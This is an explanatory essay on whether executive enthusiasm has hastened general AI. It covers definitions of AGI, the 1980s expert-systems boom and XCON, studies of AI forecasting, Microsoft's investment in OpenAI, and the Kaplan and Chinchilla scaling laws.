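# Corporate enthusiasm and general AI: has executive attention hastened it, and is the hype justified?

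## What general AI means and how a company can hasten it

In September 2026 some technology executives said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Critics disputed this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic, replied that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to the consultancy Forrester's commentary *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

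AGI usually means an AI system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, rather than at just one, such as chess. "Strong AI" is an older name for the same idea and is still sometimes used. *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), a March AFP dispatch published in The Star, reported that company leaders expected "strong" computer intelligence to surpass humans soon. The philosopher John Searle instead used "strong AI" for the claim that a program could have a mind, which its performance at office work could not settle.

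At first, the term AGI was used mainly by a small group of researchers. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, they persisted through the AI winter of the 1990s, one of the field's periodic slumps. Business leaders took up the term later, and its meaning shifted. Many people now use it for machines far above the human level, although breadth of ability is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task. The first large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were barely articulate but could attempt almost any question. Citing that breadth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI was already here.

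OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, a system can fail at many jobs and still qualify, but it must do better than humans at most of them, and without needing a person at every step. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis instead requires every human cognitive capability, including the ability to produce a physical theory on the scale of general relativity or a new genre of art. He would also include physical skill. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition without ever producing a new theory.

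Some definitions of AGI are less demanding. Earlier in 2026 Huang said that AGI already existed, on a definition that R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* calls modest: an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. According to *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), OpenAI and Microsoft once tied the term to $100 billion of profit in an agreement between them. Standards also change over time. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* that he would probably have called today's models AGI had he seen them seven years ago. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reviews more than a dozen proposed tests and frameworks, from Alan Turing's imitation game onwards, and finds that none is generally accepted.

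The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts, a project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked them in December 2024 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answers implied a 50% chance by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In the same survey, the date by which machines could take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later. A machine that does every task better would be expected to manage every occupation too, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap, though it says definitions and phrasing may account for part of it. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied.

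### Three claims behind the word "hype"

Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available at the time. By this definition, whether a forecast was hype does not depend on whether it later comes true.

A financial or professional stake in general AI is a reason to check someone's claims about it, but not to think them false. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* pointed out that Huang's post also called for 400,000 of Nvidia's processors to go online. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said more generally in Fortune (2025) that companies have made big investments "and they have to pay off". Some critics have a stake too. The Decoder notes that Yann LeCun, who holds that today's LLMs are not intelligent,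 is developing a different technology.

Quarrels over hype tend to run together three claims:

- AGI exists now.
- AGI will exist within a few years.
- Today's methods, with more chips and data, are enough to reach it.

Evidence for one claim about AGI may not support another. AI systems have recently solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These results show that AI's abilities are still growing, which gives some support to the claim that AGI is a few years away. They don't support the claim that AGI exists now, at least on Hassabis's definition. He told Kantrowitz that the number of solved Erdős problems does not matter, because coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than proving one.

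In that January interview, Hassabis said that AGI was not here, that it was five to ten years away, and that reaching it would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs. By October he had shortened his estimate to two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The article also lists the problems he had called unsolved in April: continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning. A person can therefore expect AGI sooner and still believe that something is missing.

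Researchers are divided in the same way. In a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which The Decoder covered in March 2025, about three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That question was only about methods, so a respondent could doubt scaling and still expect a new method within a year. The survey also predates every model of 2026. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about all three matters. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, while 52.4% said that reaching it requires a fundamental discovery. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 of the 103 think both that a discovery is still needed and that AGI is here or less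 than about five years away. The sample is too small to show how common that view is in the field.

### How developers build a model, and what an agent adds

An LLM is a neural network, a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. Developers gather an enormous amount of text, cut it into short pieces and have the network predict each next piece. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct piece more probable. Agüera y Arcas argues, in Musser's account, that predicting the next word well takes a good deal of knowledge of the world as well as grammar, because the next word in a chemistry textbook depends on chemistry. Developers can use fitted formulas called scaling laws to predict roughly how far the errors will fall as they add computing power.

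A second round of training makes the predictor useful. Developers show the model good answers, reward the kinds of answer that people prefer, and let it attempt problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, strengthening whatever worked. After that the numbers normally stay fixed, so a model in use does not learn its job as a new employee would. Hassabis says that nobody has yet worked out how to change this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is less concerned. He told Stratechery in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it is a detail whether memory sits inside the network or in notes that the model writes for itself, and that simple notes have gone "unreasonably far". Much of the dispute over today's methods is about whether such notes can replace learning. If they can, one of the breakthroughs on Hassabis's list may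 be unnecessary.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding program performs it and returns the result as input for the model's next step. Brockman says that until recently, developers had to write a separate connector for each piece of software, and many programs offered no way to connect. The newer models can use software through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

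Time horizon measures how long a task such a system can manage. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes for each. It fails at the other half, so the horizon does not measure how long the model can work alone.

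### From an executive's decision to a model's abilities

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which in the AI industry are mostly data centres and chips. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue projected over a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month may report a run rate of $12 billion, even though it has never taken in that much in a year. Comparing capex with run rate sets money the company has spent against money it would receive if its latest month repeated for a year.

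Companies develop models by spending money on chips, researchers and data, and executives may spend it well before customers supply it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, admits that OpenAI looks odd "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and attributes this to the company's belief in a future of universal prosperity. Promises of AGI also help to raise the money. Hanna and Bender, who consider AGI a vague term that serves to attract capital, say that these promises motivate Stargate, the American data-centre programme. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said at its announcement in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Whatever one thinks of the promises, the chips exist, and Brockman says that Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 processors. A larger budget also pays for more experiments, for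 specialists who write training examples, and for artificial data where natural text runs short.

The same money can hold research back, because serving customers takes chips and engineers that research needs. When ChatGPT took off in late 2022, Brockman recalls, staff hurried to repair the login system and to move efficiency improvements from research into the product. He thinks the billion users who followed will benefit later models, and he may be right, but the staff who worked on logins had less time for research. Research could also suffer if investors are disappointed and the field loses its standing. Ben Goertzel, one of the AGI pioneers of the 1990s, remembers that anyone who talked about building a thinking machine then was taken for "a nutcase", and few people build a career or a laboratory with that reputation.

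Competition mostly affects when companies release their models. A company that fears a rival releases sooner, and a release brings in revenue, users and reports of faults that developers can correct in the next model. It also shows other companies which methods are worth funding. But releasing a model sooner doesn't mean its abilities were developed sooner. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by about August 2022, according to Brockman, and released it the following March. Pressure from a rival might have led OpenAI to release it in the autumn, and the public would have had the same model half a year sooner, with less testing.

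Rivalry slows research when companies keep their results to themselves. Brockman would not discuss Astra's architecture, so competitors must find out what OpenAI learned at their own expense. Haste can also cause an accident that halts development. In its charter, OpenAI warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Brockman now says that safety, security and alignment (making a system do what people intend) are becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

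Executives decide which research gets computing power. Brockman says OpenAI cancelled Sora, its video generator, because it didn't have enough for everything. The decision also reflected his belief, stated in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models are "going to go to AGI". Hassabis, by contrast, regards Google's video model, Veo, as a step towards a system that understands how physical objects behave, which he thinks AGI will need to make long plans in the real world. Cancelling Sora hastened AGI if Brockman is right that it was a distraction, but OpenAI will have to rebuild that component if Hassabis is right. Google can hedge, and Hassabis says his researchers pursue both larger versions of current systems and new architectures. If LeCun is right that LLMs are a dead end, the loss would be far greater, because most of the industry's money has gone into the wrong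 approach and drawn researchers away from better ones.

A reader can ask three questions about any episode of corporate enthusiasm for AI, from the expert systems of the 1980s onwards. Did the executives claim that general AI existed, that it was near, or that they already had the method? What did the money and attention change, compared with what researchers would probably have done without them? What happened to the systems and the promises afterwards? The second question is the hardest to answer, because most of the testimony comes from people defending their own decisions, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision, such as keeping Sora.

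## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1980–1993

University researchers promised general AI long before company executives did. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates this forecast to 1960, though many histories date it to 1965. Counting from 1960, the twenty years ended in 1980, just as businesses were becoming interested in AI.

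Muehlhauser thinks the forecast is less extreme than it looks, because Simon added that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This is only a partial defence. Simon expected people to keep those jobs because of relative costs, but he still thought machines would be technically able to do the work, which no machine could do in 1980.

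The other famous forecast is probably not genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it at once and later called the quotation "made up". The article's author, Brad Darrach, misspelt the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon alone for months. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Still, Minsky himself had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

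Most of the field was more cautious than Simon and Minsky. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. A critical report by James Lighthill in 1973 led the British government to stop supporting AI research in all but two universities, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, also cut back its support. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson recalled that the field turned during the 1970s from general problem-solving to specialised programs, partly because building a general system was "very hard". Industry bought these narrower programs in the 1980s.

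### How an expert system works

An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow job. Its developers interview the specialist and write down what they learn as if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, finds every rule whose conditions match the facts of the case, carries out one of them, adds the result to the facts and starts again.

Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive but forgets the controller, the circuit board that runs the drive. Three simplified rules can repair the order:

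1. If the order has a drive and no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no position and the cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller is in a slot and no cable connects it to its drive, add a cable.

At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. The new controller satisfies rule 2, so the engine puts it in a slot. Placing the controller satisfies rule 3, so the engine adds the cable. No more rules apply, and the program stops with a complete order.

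The conditions of the rules determine the sequence of steps, so nobody had to write it down. Programmers call this forward chaining. It appealed to companies because they could, in principle, add a fourth rule without rewriting the first three. But if the manufacturer brings out a drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 will add an unnecessary controller, and the program has no general knowledge of computers with which to detect the mistake.

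### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-known commercial expert system did this kind of work for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker. Customers could choose from a wide range of parts, and their orders often lacked essential ones or combined parts that didn't work together. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, DEC's technical editors checked each order by hand. They had become a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate their work had failed. John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, then wrote a rule-based program called R1, which DEC called XCON. It completed each order and drew diagrams showing the technician where each part went.

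In 1980 XCON had 772 rules and descriptions of 420 components, and a typical computer contained about 90 of these components. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports that about three different rules could follow any given rule, and that a configuration took roughly 800 steps. Trying the alternatives blindly would have been far too slow, but at almost every step XCON already had enough information to choose an acceptable one. Few tasks are like this. Doctors and managers often have to act before the deciding fact is available, so XCON's success was little evidence that rules could handle such work.

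In late 1979 six specialists checked XCON's configurations of 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in its rules. After the developers corrected them, XCON configured all 50 orders correctly. Because the second run used the same orders, it could only confirm that the corrections worked. Years of daily use are better evidence of XCON's accuracy. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy.

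Estimates of the savings differ. The Middlesex page gives $25 million a year, while the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, gives an estimated $40 million by 1986. It is unclear whether either figure allows for the considerable cost of keeping the program up to date. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company then set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train more people. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

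XCON became harder to maintain as it grew. It had about 2,500 rules by the time of Polit's article in 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 by 1987, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. The rules described DEC's products, so new products required new rules, which had to work with thousands of others. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC was writing a successor in a new language.

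### The money that followed

Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. By then nearly every major American corporation had an AI group that was using or investigating expert systems. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 systems in use and 500 in development, and saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use. On the higher estimate, XCON alone saved four times as much as all of DuPont's systems, so its savings were a poor guide to what a company could expect from a typical expert system.

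Some claims were even larger and harder to check. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a personal recollection of the period, describes a United Airlines employee who told a small conference in 1984 that a pricing system was gaining the airline over $100 million a year. The writer assumed the employee had misspoken, though others in the room believed him. Teknowledge, which sold expert-system tools, used a wine adviser with about 40 rules as its standard demonstration.

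Governments joined in after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers with many processors working in parallel on problems of logic. The Japanese government spent a little over ¥50 billion on it. In response, American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. Its goals included a self-driving military vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Britain restored funding that it had cut after Lighthill's report. Not all of this money was for AI, since the Japanese project and MCC also covered chip design and user interfaces.

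Hardware companies also benefited. Many AI programs were written in the language Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so firms such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive workstations designed for it.

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began at MCC in 1984, was the most direct attempt to give a computer general knowledge. Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their specialties because they lacked common sense, such as knowing that a person can't be in two places at once. His team set out to write down millions of such facts by hand. The project continued for decades, but it did not produce a system with a person's general understanding.

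Cyc was unusual, because most of the corporate enthusiasm was for useful programs in narrow fields. Muehlhauser finds the evidence mixed but concludes that human-level AI was not the main subject of the enthusiasm. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. A 1982 article in Fortune magazine opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of "genuine intelligence", but the rest was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

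DEC's experience suggests how the money affected research. Its main expert-systems group had to get its funding from other departments, and Polit noted that these favoured projects with quick results over longer work that might have supported many applications. A department with a backlog of orders had far more reason to pay for a program that cleared it than for research into common sense. Several groups inside the company also competed for the few trained AI researchers. DEC later created a central organisation to correct this.

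### The collapse

At a panel discussion in 1984, Drew McDermott, a senior AI researcher (not the McDermott who wrote XCON), warned that expectations were too high and that the field should act to prevent an "AI winter". The same year, Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques, which cheaper computing had made practical.

The decline began in the late 1980s and had several causes. Expert systems were brittle. They could match a specialist on cases their rules covered but fail absurdly on cases just outside them. Companies could reduce these failures by adding rules, but more rules meant more maintenance. DEC could justify the expense for XCON because it used the system on tens of thousands of orders. A company that built a system for a rarer decision had fewer uses over which to spread the cost, and it might still have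 a specialist nearby to ask.

Ordinary workstations became fast enough to run Lisp, and customers stopped paying extra for machines built specially for it. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics followed in 1993. DARPA reduced its spending on AI in the late 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation project built parallel computers that worked, but industry had little use for them because conventional processors had improved so quickly.

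Corporate enthusiasm lasted longer than this might suggest. A review of *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Los Angeles Times, October 1988) said the book left "little doubt" that advances such as AI were dramatically changing how some major corporations worked. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a pioneer of expert systems, co-wrote the book. Five years later, in *Tiger in a Cage* (1993), he wrote that the dream of a super-intelligent computer had been partly realised "for narrow areas of human endeavor". He had an interest in a favourable verdict, but XCON's record supports him. Many of the programs worked, but the businesses that had grown up to sell AI did much worse than the technique.

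### Does AI hype always fail?

Muehlhauser found that extreme optimism about AI was strongest between 1956 and 1973, and that even then it was far from universal. He had gone back to the original sources to test a common lesson drawn from this history, that AI researchers always promise too much and so current forecasts must be wrong too. In 1961, for example, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed. At the same event, John Pierce of Bell Labs listened to Minsky's predictions about what one IBM machine might do and asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

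The best critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report argued that the methods of the day would not lead to human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that with less than 15 hours of study in the 1960s he might well have believed the optimists, and that with more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he is judging with hindsight. But a funder at the time could have found good reasons for doubt. Those reasons concerned particular methods, so they don't automatically apply to others.

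The statistical case for distrusting AI forecasts comes mainly from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50% chance. He and Sotala then measured the number of years between each forecast and its predicted date.

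The paper classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of them (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed a similar pattern. The paper concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that people tend to place AI about twenty years away whenever they are asked. It also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

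The comparison between experts and amateurs turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column for expertise. The authors had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and they agreed that the finding was an error. An AI researcher who gave detailed reasons could count as a non-expert, while Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong recounted the predictions by profession:

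| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they appear to differ. Even after the correction, people still tend to predict AI in a couple of decades, and this tendency is strongest among those who work on AGI. These people may know more about the subject, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

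AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. Six date from before 1980, and all six put AI closer than the whole set's median of 30 years away. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it only 1.6% of the time, so the early forecasters probably were unusually optimistic. Among later predictions, those made before and after 2000 look much alike. Public statements also tend to give dates about ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. This is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that someone volunteers, including those of today's executives.

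The fifteen failed forecasts are weaker evidence against human-level AI than they seem. It did not exist in 2012, so every forecast with an earlier date had failed, whether AI arrives in 2030 or never. The median date in the original data was 2030, so at least half of the predictions have yet to come due. However, a forecast of "about twenty years" carries little information, since people have been making it for decades. Armstrong and Sotala recommend much greater uncertainty about dates, which allows for AI arriving sooner as well as later.

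They also distinguish between progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, and progress by insight. People can predict grind fairly well, as in scheduling an engineering project, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. A forecast based on faster computers therefore needs a good argument that no new insight is required, and many forecasts in the collection left that argument out.

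### What the boom did for general AI

The expert-systems boom probably did little to hasten general AI. It paid for useful software, trained engineers and brought AI into ordinary business, but it concentrated on tasks that didn't require general intelligence. The neural networks behind today's models came from a different line of research. Russell and Norvig report that funding for that research had dwindled to almost nothing after 1969. If companies had spent less on expert systems, some talented people might have worked on neural networks instead, though the computers of the 1980s were far too slow to train anything like a modern model.

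The boom also does not fully explain the poor standing of general AI that Goertzel remembered from the 1990s. Muehlhauser found that few experts had discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect since about 1973. The failed promises of AI's founders had already done much to discredit the idea, though the bust may have made matters worse.

The comparison with the present boom is weakest on technology. DEC had to pay people to write and revise thousands of rules for one task, whereas a language model acquires its abilities from training and can attempt tasks that nobody prepared it for. The aims also differ. DEC wanted correct orders and got them, while several of today's companies have told investors that they are building general AI. A modern equivalent of XCON would not fulfil that promise, however profitable it was.

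The comparison with expert systems is more useful when it comes to upkeep. A language model also goes out of date as products and prices change, unless its users supply the new facts or its developers retrain it. Either takes much less effort per fact than rewriting XCON did. But a company that counts only the first year's savings from an AI system can still make the mistake that Polit warned about in 1984.

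## Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the bet on scale, 2019–2023

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI. Unlike DEC with its expert systems, Microsoft was paying for research that might never produce the intended technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the announcement that AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history". Documents from two later lawsuits show that Microsoft's executives were more immediately concerned about Google.

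### How Microsoft decided

Microsoft first courted OpenAI as a customer for Azure, its cloud computing business. This account comes from GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents, many from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2016 OpenAI did its research on Amazon's computers, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for a $10 million commitment. Microsoft won it over by donating $50 million of computing over three years. Microsoft predicted a "halo effect" for Azure in an internal presentation.

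In June 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers to train a program that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, who worked on Microsoft's cloud business, told Nadella that the cost made it a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. Musk was also telling people that OpenAI was close to big AGI breakthroughs. Microsoft's leaders had heard this claim by early 2018 but were not persuaded. According to TechCentral.ie, Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI.

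A failure inside Microsoft did more to change their minds. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, sent Nadella and Bill Gates the email now known as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Google had built a language model called BERT and published its design. Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of the larger version, which had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), because its computers were inadequate. Google had finished its model at least six months before Microsoft started, giving it a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott pointed to better answers in Google Search and to Gmail's automatic completion of sentences, which was "getting scarily good". He said he had been wrong to dismiss the AI laboratories while they competed at games. Microsoft, he wrote, was "multiple years behind the competition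 in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

Nadella replied the same day, copying in Amy Hood, the finance chief, and said the email explained why he wanted the deal. Fortune (2024) reported that the exchange came to light through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. The legible parts are about computers, staff and language software and do not mention AGI, though much of the email is redacted.

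That same month, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for the $1 billion. According to GeekWire's 2026 report on his testimony, Scott argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of computers to build. Google already had such a customer in its own researchers. Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, most of Microsoft's profit from the deal would come from OpenAI's spending on Azure. Microsoft could therefore gain even if nobody ever built AGI.

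### What OpenAI received

The agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to its technology and an option to invest a second billion. Special terms covered what would happen if OpenAI achieved AGI. Within six months the two companies had built their first joint AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the language model it released in May 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the training took 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need nine and a half years to do that many. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is almost 70 times higher.

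In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more but didn't disclose the deal for almost two years. In January 2023 it committed another $10 billion, bringing the total to $13 billion. ChatGPT, released less than two months earlier, cannot have prompted this commitment, because the companies had been negotiating since the previous summer. Nadella was already worried in April 2022, when he wrote in an email, which GeekWire reported from the trial, that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

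The money came with pressure to sell. According to notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed the revenue to justify the next investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation.

Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and that it diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams. The deal therefore added less computing power to AI research as a whole than OpenAI gained. Microsoft's total spending connected with OpenAI had passed $100 billion by 2026, but that includes running the products for customers, so it is a poor measure of the deal's contribution to research.

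### The formulas behind the bet

The best-known argument for spending on scale appeared six months after the first investment. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a team mostly from OpenAI measured how a model's errors fall as developers use more computing power, or compute.

The measure of error is called loss. Before each token (a short piece of text), the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, one that always gives it 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that predicts perfectly has a loss of zero.

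Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on as many as 23 billion tokens of web pages. When they chose the best model size for each budget, the results fitted a simple power law:

L = (C₀ / C)ᵏ

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. C₀ is a constant that depends on how the developers split text into tokens, and k is about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by 11%, so returns diminish predictably. The detailed shape of the network made little difference. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, this looked like progress by grind, which a company can budget for.

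The same work gave advice on how to use a larger budget: for ten times the compute, make the model about five times larger and give it only twice as much text. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, disagreed. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), they trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase model size and training text at the same rate. They also fitted a different formula:

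L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss, as before.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly.
- A and B are fitted constants. They set how much error comes from the model's limited size and from the limited amount of text.
- The exponents a and b, about 0.34 and 0.28, set how quickly those two errors shrink as N and D grow.

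Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that parameter.

With ten times the compute, a company can increase the product N × D tenfold, and the formula gives the lowest loss when N grows about 2.8 times and D about 3.5 times. The error from limited size then falls by a factor of 2.8^0.34 and the error from limited text by 3.5^0.28, both about 1.42. Each drops to about 70% of its former value, so the reducible error, meaning everything above E, falls by about 30%. If the loss was 2.1 and E is 1.7, the reducible part shrinks from 0.4 to 0.28, and the total loss falls only 6%, to 1.98. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute.

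DeepMind tested its advice by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes most large models of the time as severely undertrained by this standard of about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was one of them, with 175 billion parameters and, judging by its compute, fewer than 300 billion training tokens, or under two per parameter. By the Chinchilla ratio, OpenAI should have used the same compute to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The new supercomputer's first famous product was therefore an inefficient use of it, and more spending alone would not have corrected the ratio of tokens to parameters.

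Hoffmann's formula needed correction too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of the DeepMind data and refitted the formula, because the published values did not match the data well. The refit supports the advice to increase model size and training text about equally, which follows from the formula only if a and b are nearly equal. The 30% in the example is therefore approximate. With a and b both at 0.35, ten times the compute would cut the reducible error by 33%.

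Extrapolation is a bigger problem, since a company deciding on a record-breaking training run has only smaller runs to go by. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits the original data well but becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates beyond the compute it was fitted on. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own law to fail eventually. Their recipe added so little text as compute grew that their compute law would at some point predict a lower loss than their data law allowed. They put that point at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested it might mark the best a model of this kind could do. GPT-4 used more than twenty times as much compute, so a company that had treated their estimate as a limit would have stopped too early.

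### Why lower error is not general ability

None of these formulas contains a term for intelligence. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a legal contract are routine. A model that leaves out a single "not" may reverse the meaning of a clause while its average loss hardly changes. Kaplan and colleagues warned that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks. They added that a smooth loss curve might conceal sudden gains in ability, so falling loss could either overstate or understate progress.

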